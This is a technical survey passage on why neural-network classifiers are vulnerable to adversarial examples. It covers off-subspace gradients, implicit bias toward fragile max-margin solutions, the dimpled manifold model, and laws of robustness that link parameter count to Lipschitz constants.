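The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. Each output weight $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, chosen at random. Training changes only the vectors $w_i$, whose entries start as independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. All inputs lie in a linear subspace, and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to it.

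The derivative of $N(x)$ with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ when the neuron is active ($w_i^\top x > 0$) and zero otherwise. Every update is therefore a linear combination of training inputs, as in the linear model, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. These perpendicular parts make the output sensitive to moves out of the subspace. If $k$ neurons are active at an input $x_0$, the perpendicular part of the gradient of $N$ at $x_0$ is a sum of $k$ random vectors. Its typical length is $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$, and Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with probability $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

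For example, suppose that images of 784 pixels lie in a 32-dimensional subspace and that half the neurons are active. The off-subspace gradient then has length about 0.69. If the output is 1, the decision boundary is, to first order, 1.4 away in the off-subspace direction, whereas an input with coordinates around 1 has length about 28. The network's width affects this estimate only through the share of active neurons.

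A large gradient does not prove that an attack succeeds, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation whose effect they can control. To lower a positive output, it moves the input along the leftover parts of all neurons with negative output weights and against those of all neurons with positive ones. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the leftover parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so this move raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one. A perturbation of length at most

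$$8\sqrt2\;N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}$$

then changes the predicted class with high probability, where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that oppose the current prediction. The direction is the same for every input, up to sign, and only the required distance varies.

The required distance grows with the network's output, but training on the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yN(x)})$, nearly stops once the outputs are large, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially. Melamed and colleagues estimate that after any realistic number of steps, the training inputs closest to the boundary have outputs at most of order $\log^2 d$. When $d$ is large, the perturbation required for these inputs is much shorter than the inputs themselves, whose length is of order $\sqrt d$.

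### Smaller starting values and a weight penalty

The derivation suggests two remedies. One is to start from smaller random values. With starting entries of standard deviation $\beta$, the off-subspace gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. Choosing $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$ reduces this bound to at most $1/\sqrt d$. By the same first-order estimate, an attack then has to be about as long as the input. For 784 pixels, the starting values must be about 40 times smaller than usual.

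The other remedy is to add a penalty $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$. The gradient of the data loss has no component along the leftover parts, so each step of size $\eta$ multiplies them by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, shrinking them fortyfold takes about 37,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues trained a network of width 100 on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane until its outputs reached a margin of 0.3. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the line. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding a penalty, moved the boundary much further away in the perpendicular direction. They saw the same pattern in a five-layer network with all layers trained. They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace and attacked 200 random points. With smaller starting weights in the first layer,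 attacks had to move the points further when they could go in any direction or only off the subspace, but there was almost no difference for attacks confined to the subspace.

### Why a large margin can make a network fragile

Fragility within the span has a different origin, which depends on the solution that training favours. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, established what this solution is in the limit of long training. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it, as in two-layer ReLU networks. Suppose gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the logistic or exponential loss reaches a small enough training loss. The parameter vector $\theta$ then grows without limit, and its direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

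$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i .$$

Every well-behaved minimum satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and so does a stationary point, but a stationary point need not be a minimum. For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem also maximizes the distance from the training inputs to the decision boundary. This need not hold for a network, because $\|\theta\|$ measures the size of the parameters in all layers, not the sensitivity of the output to the input.

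Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the difference with $d$ perpendicular training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, half in each class. Take $d = 10{,}000$, so that each input has length 100. Two networks, each with one neuron per training input, give every input an output of $+1$ or $-1$ as its label requires:

- In the robust network, neuron $i$ has weights $2x_i/d$ and bias $-1$. At a training input, only its own neuron is active, and every other neuron is well below its threshold. No perturbation shorter than 50 can change the predicted class.
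- In the fragile network, neuron $i$ has weights $x_i/d$ and no bias. At a training input, all the other neurons sit exactly at their thresholds. A perturbation of length 2.83 can switch on the 5,000 neurons of the opposite class, each by only 0.0004, and together they change the output from 1 to $-1$.

The minimization favours the fragile network because the inputs are long, so even small weights produce an output of 1, whereas a bias of $-1$ counts in full toward the parameter length. With scale divided between the layers to minimize the squared parameter length, that squared length is about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one (calculated here, not taken from the paper). Merging each class's 5,000 neurons into one lowers it further, to 2.8, and a perturbation of length 1 is then enough to bring the output to zero.

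The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to every stationary point, whatever the network's width or starting values. The training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, each class makes up at least a share $c$ of the $n$ examples, and

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two training inputs. A single vector $z$ proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$, then changes the predicted class of every training input when the adversary subtracts it from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. A robust network exists for the same data, and changing its predictions takes a perturbation whose length is a constant fraction of $\sqrt d$.

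The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each $w_j$ is a linear combination of training inputs. In a neuron with a positive output weight, the coefficient of $x_i$ is either zero or has the sign of $y_i$. Since the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ has a positive inner product with the weights of every such neuron and a negative one with the weights of every neuron whose output weight is negative. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example therefore does not increase the contribution of the neurons with positive output weights. It also pushes every neuron with a negative output weight past its threshold, far enough to reverse the network's output.

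Vardi and colleagues also tested larger training sets, with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples drawn at random from a sphere in up to 1,000 dimensions. They trained the networks until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92 per cent of the examples then lay within 10 per cent of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the class of all of these examples. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The labels were random, so the experiments do not separate the effect of margin maximization from that of fitting noise, although the theorem does because it holds for any labels.

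### Clusters and fresh test inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to test inputs, which matters because a classifier that is fragile only at its training inputs might still be robust in use. The extension also covers training sets that can have many more examples than dimensions. The inputs come from $k$ clusters whose centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all inputs in cluster $j$ have the same label $y_j$. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, but not so many that clusters of opposite classes begin to overlap in the sample, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies nearly all test inputs correctly. Yet a perturbation proportional to $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ changes the predicted class of nearly all of them. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where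 $c$ is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Unlike Hao and Zhang's theorem about networks, this result does not depend on the NTK regime.

Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has a negative bias that keeps it inactive on all other clusters, so the output at a given input depends on only one cluster's direction. They contrast this network with the linear classifier $\sum_j y_j\mu_j/d$, which is sensitive to all $k$ directions at once, and prove that trained networks are also sensitive to all of them.

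The size of the contrast depends on the number of clusters. Suppose the centres are exactly perpendicular and the inputs lie within about 1 of them. In 10,000 dimensions, the theorem's conditions allow at most 26 clusters. With 25, the linear classifier's output reaches zero after a perturbation of length 20, compared with 50 for the robust network. In a million dimensions with 1,600 clusters, the distances are 25 and 500. (These figures are calculated here and apply at the cluster centres.)

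Exact fitting alone cannot explain this fragility. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, also fits every training label exactly, but Frei and colleagues point out that changing its predictions on the same tight clusters takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$. Nearest-neighbour regression did badly under attack in Peng and Yang's simulations, but the labels were noisy. With clean, well-separated clusters, the network is fragile because its training method is biased towards small parameters.

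A different architecture can reverse that preference. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version and analyses the same kind of clustered data. The neurons then tend to align with individual cluster centres, and the trained classifier is accurate and withstands attacks up to a constant radius. In experiments on real data sets, shallow networks with this activation are also much more robust than ReLU networks.

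A short calculation suggests why the activation matters. Suppose there are $K$ perpendicular cluster centres of length 1. A neuron whose weight vector has length 1 and points at their average has an inner product of $1/\sqrt K$ with each centre. With a ReLU activation, its responses to the centres add up to $\sqrt K$. A neuron pointing at a single centre has a total response of only 1, so a ReLU network gains by sharing neurons between clusters. If the activation raises the response to the power $q$, the shared neuron's total becomes $K^{1-q/2}$. This is less than 1 when $q$ is greater than 2, so neurons that each point at a single centre are then the better choice.

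### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

The limiting form of the weights is also a reason to doubt the leftover argument. At a stationary point, every $w_j$ is a linear combination of training inputs, so if the inputs lie exactly in a subspace, the weights do too. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) conclude in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the vulnerability Melamed and colleagues found comes from large starting values and finite training, and disappears at convergence. More precisely, the leftover parts keep their size while the other weights grow without limit, so the relative influence of the leftover parts vanishes.

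However, the parameters grow very slowly. At an output of 10, the gradient of the logistic loss is only about 0.00005. Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate by 10 per cent every 100 iterations to approach the limit. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting values still matter in practice. Under squared error, the parameters of a linear model converge to a finite vector, and what remains of their starting values never becomes negligible.

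Haldar and colleagues propose a source of off-manifold fragility that persists after training converges. In their model, the signal has $d$ intrinsic dimensions and the observed input has $D$ ambient dimensions, a gap of $g = D - d$. Each cluster also has its own random shift, with variance $\tau^2$ in every ambient coordinate. The shift indicates only which cluster an input belongs to, but it affects the learned weights because it is part of the training inputs. An adversary can exploit this by perturbing the input in the extra dimensions.

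Their theorem bounds the length of such an attack by a constant times $d/(c\sqrt{kg\tau^2})$. If $\tau^2 = d/D$, this expression equals $\tfrac1c\sqrt{d/k}\,\sqrt{D/g}$. For $d = 100$, the last factor falls only from 1.41 to 1.005 as $D$ rises from 200 to 10,000, so the Euclidean length of the attack soon stops shrinking. But the largest change to any single coordinate tends to zero, because the attack spreads over more coordinates.

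Estimates suggest that image data has far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixel values. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, three methods give estimates of 38, 13 and 15. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the estimates are 9, 28 and 32.

Haldar and colleagues widened the gap by adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without changing the distances between images. With wider borders, convolutional networks lost more accuracy under attacks of the same strength, and the Euclidean length needed for a successful attack levelled off, as the theory predicts. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

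They also trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, to distinguish dogs from churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant, between 21 and 23 by one method, while the number of input values grew from 12,288 to 307,200. The classifiers reached about 99 per cent accuracy at every resolution, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to the same change per pixel.

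Neither the border nor the extra resolution forces a classifier to be less robust. A network that ignored the border would be just as robust as it would be without one, and a network that first averaged the pixels down to the lower resolution would withstand the same change per pixel as one trained at that resolution. The loss of robustness therefore comes from the solution that training selects. The border experiment isolates the effect of the dimension gap better, because a higher resolution also changes how much of the scene each convolutional filter covers, which could make the network rely on finer texture regardless of the gap.

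The evidence on remedies differs between the two models. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, smaller starting values and a weight penalty improved robustness only slightly, and networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks, as would be expected if they had learned to use the clusters' shifts. In Melamed and colleagues' model, the off-subspace weights come only from the random start, so shrinking them does no harm. Real images probably involve both mechanisms, since their low-variance directions contain some variation and some information about the class.

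### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) had earlier proposed how such a solution develops during training. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the image manifold. Shamir and colleagues assume that training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole manifold, in a clinging phase. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary then develops shallow bulges that put each training image on its correct side. Large gradients perpendicular to the manifold make this easier, because a small shift in the boundary then changes the output enough to fit a label.

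In this picture, an adversary needs to move an image only a short way off the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from all natural images, including those of the target class. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. The model also offers an explanation for an experiment by Ilyas and co-authors, who trained a network only on adversarially altered images, each labeled with its target class. The network classified many unaltered test images correctly, although every training label looked wrong to a person. According to Shamir and colleagues, the altered images form a displaced copy of the manifold, and fitting their labels returns the boundary to nearly its original position.

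Two-layer networks trained on points along a line or in a plane visibly go through both phases. For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They then divided each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold:

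| Data set | Input dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Perturbation length divided by length of its on-manifold part | Same ratio expected for a random vector | On-manifold attack distance, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Purely off-manifold attacks needed only 1 to 3 per cent more distance than unrestricted attacks, whereas on-manifold attacks needed about four to six times as much. On-manifold perturbations also looked meaningful, for instance adding a loop to turn a 7 into a 9.

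The main objection is that most of these numbers follow from counting dimensions. The manifold has so few dimensions that almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to it. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, the ratio in the fourth column would be close to that in the fifth, and on-manifold attacks would have to go further by the same factor. The measured perturbations are less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet, and slightly more perpendicular on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues report this comparison and suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can separate its classes. The measurements support the claim that most of the sensitivity lies off the manifold, but they do not show that training creates it there, since random starting weights would produce much the same ratios.

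The evidence for the clinging phase on real images is also limited. When ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, is trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary falls quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuates. But Shamir and colleagues note that the distance is already small before training. They also determine the directions of the manifold at an autoencoder's reconstruction of each image, and these may not be its directions at the original. They report that the reconstructions differ from the originals by an average distance of 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on ImageNet, whereas the unrestricted attacks have lengths of only about 0.3 and 0.15.

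### From small networks to image classifiers

At the scale of real data, the theorems' conditions are very restrictive. For inputs with 784 dimensions, calculation from the stated conditions gives these limits:

- Melamed and colleagues' attack theorem covers at most three hidden neurons if the data lie in a 32-dimensional subspace.
- Vardi and colleagues' theorem typically covers about four training examples if the inputs are random points on a sphere.
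- Frei and colleagues' theorem covers two clusters, even if the clusters are tight and their centres exactly perpendicular.

The limits probably come from the proof methods more than from the phenomena. The gradient bound of Melamed and colleagues has no limit on width, and Vardi and colleagues observed short universal perturbations with far more examples than their theorem allows. For networks of practical size, however, the support comes from experiments rather than the theorems.

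Two other assumptions are harder to set aside. The limit theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky requires a network's output to scale with a fixed power of the parameters. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally break this property, so the theorem does not cover ResNet18 or ResNet50. Natural images are also far from perpendicular to one another, because neighbouring pixels are similar and many photographs share a broad layout of light and dark.

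The appearance of adversarial perturbations is another reason for caution. The implicit-bias theorems predict an attack along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. With only a few clusters per class, this perturbation should look like a faint image of the target class superimposed on a negative of the original class. Perturbations that fool ordinary image classifiers usually look like noise, which fits sensitivity off the manifold better. The implicit-bias theorems could still account for the noise if each class consisted of very many small clusters, because their centres would blur together in the sum.

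## The view that too few parameters cause it: laws of robustness

A training method can select a robust fit only if the model can represent one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small models often cannot. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the true function does, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Fitting $n$ labels generally takes about $n$ parameters, but doing so with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$ takes about $nd$.

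### The law and the condition on the data

The labels lie between −1 and 1, the inputs have length about 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With high probability over the training data, every function $f$ in the model satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

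where $C$ hides constants and logarithms. The true function has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training labels, so any function that does better by $\epsilon$ has fitted some of the noise. For an exact fit $\epsilon = \sigma^2$, and the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. For some constant $c$, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ must obey

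$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 0 .$$

Smooth functions therefore barely vary on such data. With 784 dimensions and $c = 1$, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its average by more than 0.1 on at most 4 per cent of inputs, and by more than 0.2 on fewer than one in a million. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate satisfy the condition, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Inputs spread along a single line do not, because position along the line is a smooth function that varies a lot. The theorem also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, as long as there are not too many components relative to the number of examples. For data on some curved surfaces, $d$ is the dimension of the surface, not of the space around it.

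### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof counts candidates. Suppose 60,000 inputs in 784 dimensions have random labels, half of them $+1$ and half $-1$, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant 5. (The numbers in this example are calculated here, with $c = 1$.)

If the function's average is at most zero, the function differs from its average by at least 1 wherever it equals $+1$. By isoperimetry, a difference this large occurs with probability at most $2e^{-784/50}$, or about $3\times10^{-7}$. To fit the data, it must occur at all 30,000 inputs with label $+1$, and the probability of that is at most about $10^{-195{,}000}$. If the average is at least zero, the same argument applies to the label $-1$.

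A model with 100,000 parameters, each of which can take ten values, contains $10^{100{,}000}$ functions. The probability that any of them fits the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 is at most about $10^{-95{,}000}$. With a million parameters there are $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the argument no longer excludes a smooth fit. In general, a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the data with probability roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$, so the logarithm of the number of functions must be at least about $nd/L^2$. That logarithm is about $p$, so $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is the law of robustness.

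Real parameters take infinitely many values, so the proof places a fine grid over them. This works if the parameters are bounded and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. The result depends only logarithmically on the fineness of the grid. To cover functions that fit only part of the noise, the proof bounds the chance that a smooth function correlates with the noise, instead of the chance that it matches every label.

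The same counting argument applies to compressed networks. If only $s$ of the $p$ parameters are nonzero, $s\log p$ replaces $p$ in the bound, so the law still applies to a large network that is pruned after training.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, any two training inputs are far apart, so a sum of bumps can fit arbitrary labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Each bump is centred on one training input and falls to zero before reaching any other. Describing this sum takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, which is 47 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels.

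### The two-layer conjecture and the size of the weights

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered random $\pm1$ labels on inputs from a sphere of radius 1. They conjectured that any network with $k$ neurons that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$, and that some network attains this bound. Since $k$ neurons have about $kd$ parameters, the bound agrees with $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

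About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, but if the conjecture holds, a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d$, and keeping the constant bounded takes roughly one neuron per example. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the two network sizes are about 77 and 60,000 neurons, up to constants. The larger network can use the neuron $10\max(x_i^\top x-0.9,\,0)$ for each example $x_i$. This neuron equals 1 at $x_i$, is zero at every other training input, and has slope 10.

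At the other extreme, the network is a single linear neuron, and its smoothest exact fit is the minimum-norm interpolator. Bubeck and colleagues show that when $n$ is a small enough fraction of $d$, this interpolator's norm is at most $\sqrt{2n}$, which matches the conjectured bound for one neuron up to a constant.

They also trained networks on data of this kind and measured the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. As the dimension grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with as many neurons as examples, but grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ in networks with $10n/d$ neurons.

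Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound only in special cases, for example when there are about as many examples as dimensions. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved it for two-layer networks with bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also assumes bounded weights, but the bound can grow as fast as any fixed power of $n$ and $d$.

With three layers, some such bound is necessary, because a single real number can store any amount of information if its size is unlimited. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter. The signs of the coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ cells, which can be labeled in $2^{2^d}$ ways, and the parameter selects one of these labelings. In ten dimensions, the parameter ranges up to a number with 309 digits. The network's Lipschitz constant grows only like $d^{3/2}$, but with high probability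 some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of the random labels on as many as $2^d/100$ examples. With $p = 1$ and that many examples, the law would require a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with $d$. The activation function is artificial, and Bubeck and Sellke have no formula for it.

*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, proves the conjecture for two-layer networks up to one logarithmic factor, without any bound on the weights. The proof covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU neuron bends the network's function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$ at a bend, so a function with small $L$ has only small bends, however large the weights. Shmalo therefore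 counts functions instead of weights. The bound depends on the number of distinct bends, so redundant neurons do not weaken it.

The argument fails for smooth activations. Two neurons whose thresholds differ by a small $h$, with output weights $1/h$ and $-1/h$, compute a difference quotient of the activation. For a ReLU this is a ramp of slope $1/h$, which becomes steeper as $h$ shrinks. For a smooth activation it approaches the derivative, so the weights can grow without limit while the function stays smooth. The conjecture remains open for these activations, beyond very small widths, when the dimension is moderate relative to the number of examples.

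### What the law implies for MNIST and ImageNet

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and a network with a million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is $\sqrt{47} \approx 7$, up to constants and logarithms. This assumes noise of variance 1, as when the labels are random signs. If the labels are $\pm1$ and a random 2 per cent of them are flipped, $\sigma$ is 0.28 and the figure falls to about 2.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, proves a version of the law with every constant explicit. Even under the most favourable assumptions, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant in this example is at least about 0.007. Fitting both $+1$ and $-1$ on inputs at most 2 apart already requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Peter did not optimize the constants, but the gap means that the law describes how robustness scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$ and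 does not certify that a particular network is fragile.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and co-authors, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but in the definition of isoperimetry a sphere of radius $r < 1$ behaves as if it had $d/r^2$ dimensions. They therefore consider values from 15 to 150, which give an $nd$ of about 1 million to 10 million. This range partly overlaps the observed one and is much closer to it than the estimate from the usual rule of one parameter per example.

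Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative", with good reason. The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten. At the lower end of that range, the figure of 7 for a million parameters falls to about 1, so the law no longer restricts such a network. The experiments also measured robust accuracy under limited changes to each pixel, not the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean changes. And because MNIST has few wrong labels, they let $\sigma^2$ stand for the difficult part of the task, which accounts for a couple of per cent of error.

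For ImageNet, with 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to a billion, and they raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models do not yet exist because networks are too small. Their estimate implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. One study they cite estimates it at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range already in use.

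### Noise and geometry as joint conditions

The law requires both label noise and a condition on the inputs, so it does not support either the noise explanation or the geometric one on its own. Without noise, the model could include a smooth true function that has few parameters and fits every label. Bubeck and Sellke expect noise-free versions of the law to exist, but these would have to account for the training algorithm.

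The factor $d$ comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022; published at ICML 2023) drops this condition and allows any inputs in a ball of radius 1. A smooth function can vary much more on such inputs, so the probability that a single function fits random labels can be up to about $e^{-n/L^2}$ instead of $e^{-nd/L^2}$. The bound on the Lipschitz constant weakens to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For 60,000 examples and a million parameters, this is about 0.24, which is too small to impose any restriction.

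Wu and colleagues suggest on this basis that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a robust fit, and note that networks with a million parameters can fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 robustly. The experiment is relevant evidence for this, but the theorem is not, because a weaker lower bound means only that less can be proved without knowing the data. Wu and colleagues also present their result as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with weights of polynomial size. But the conjecture has the number of neurons under the square root where their bound has the number of parameters, so their bound is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

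Their other theorem holds for models of any size. Every function that fits the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$, because many of the $n$ inputs in the ball must have a neighbour within a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$, and the noise on the two labels usually differs. With 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 245 in two dimensions, about 2 in fifteen and 1.01 in 784. The distance $n^{-1/d}$ is also the critical attack radius that Peng and Yang found for exact fits. In few dimensions, then, extra parameters cannot make a fit to noisy labels robust, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain its lack of robustness.

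Isoperimetry also limits how much a robust function can vary. On a single isoperimetric distribution in 784 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 typically differs from its average by only about $1/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.04$. The sum of bumps is an extreme case, since it predicts zero for nearly every new input. A function that varies by about 1 over such data must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d$. The law gives the same bound when $p = n$, so it adds nothing for such a function once there are more parameters than examples. A useful predictor can have a small Lipschitz constant only if the data lie in separate clusters, so that the function can change in the gaps between them. It therefore matters that the theorem covers mixtures.

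Peter relaxes four assumptions of the law:

- The inputs may have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The rate stays the same, but the theorem applies only while the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is below about $61n$. It therefore shows that models with about as many parameters as examples are fragile, but not that a robust fit takes $nd$ parameters. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.
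- If the inputs form a mixture, the average of the components' constants $c$ replaces the largest one, which improves the bound when a few rare components are badly behaved.
- If the function has $K$ outputs, the bound on its Lipschitz constant loses a factor of $\sqrt K$, or nothing if the noise is independent of the input.
- The inputs may form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before. The rate is again unchanged, but the limit on the number of parameters is even lower than for heavy tails, at most about $n/2{,}700$.

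### Classifiers and average distance to the boundary

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness because rescaling the classifier's scores changes the constant but not the decisions. It also depends only on the function's steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, which they call class stability. They treat a finite set of classifiers, with the logarithm of their number as $p$, and assume that $p$ is at least $n$. Suppose that every classifier in the set has a true error rate of at least $\epsilon$, because of wrong labels or a poor choice of model. Under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, any classifier whose training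 error is lower than the best true error rate by $\epsilon$ then has a class stability of at most about

$$\max\left\{\frac1\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{d}}\right\}$$

up to constants. An average distance comparable to the length of the inputs therefore requires about $nd$ parameters. The paper passed peer review for the ICLR 2026 conference, as the conference proceedings record.

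On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, the theorem adds little. If a classifier divides a sphere into two equal halves, the average distance to its boundary is greatest when the boundary is a flat cut through the centre, and even then it is only about $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in 784 dimensions. All balanced classifiers are therefore unstable in this sense, whatever their size, and the theorem's bound, which is at least of order $1/\sqrt d$, does not restrict them further. The theorem does restrict classifiers that assign nearly all inputs to one class. It could also restrict balanced classifiers on data with separate clusters, to which von Berg and colleagues say their framework readily extends.

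In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, class stability rose with network width and followed the same trend as test accuracy. Measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative. The trend agrees with the law, but widening a network changes more than the number of functions it can represent, so the experiments do not test the proposed mechanism separately.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data are related. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, gives a partial answer. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits every training label exactly, an attack of radius $\rho$ can raise its squared error on the training data to at most $L^2\rho^2$. On new data whose labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, every function has an expected squared error of at least $\sigma^2$.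 Robust test error therefore exceeds robust training error by at least $\sigma^2 - L^2\rho^2$. For a noise variance of 0.1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The bound for all smooth functions together is again of order $n^{1/d}$, while the bound for functions with small error also depends on the attack radius. The gap comes from unpredictable noise in the test labels and would be just as large for an exact fit that is as robust as the true function, so the gap itself is not evidence of fragility.

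### What the law implies for large models

Hao and Zhang say their theorem on the minimum-norm interpolator disproves a "seemingly natural conjecture" suggested by the work of Bubeck and his co-authors, that overparameterization with benign overfitting also benefits robustness. The theorem does not conflict with the law, which gives a necessary condition. Under the law, a fit to noise with too few parameters is fragile, and Hao and Zhang show that a fit with many parameters can be fragile as well. Wu and colleagues had already written that overparameterization is "only a necessary but not sufficient condition". Hao and Zhang themselves remark that the earlier works "do not conclusively demonstrate" that overparameterization is effective.

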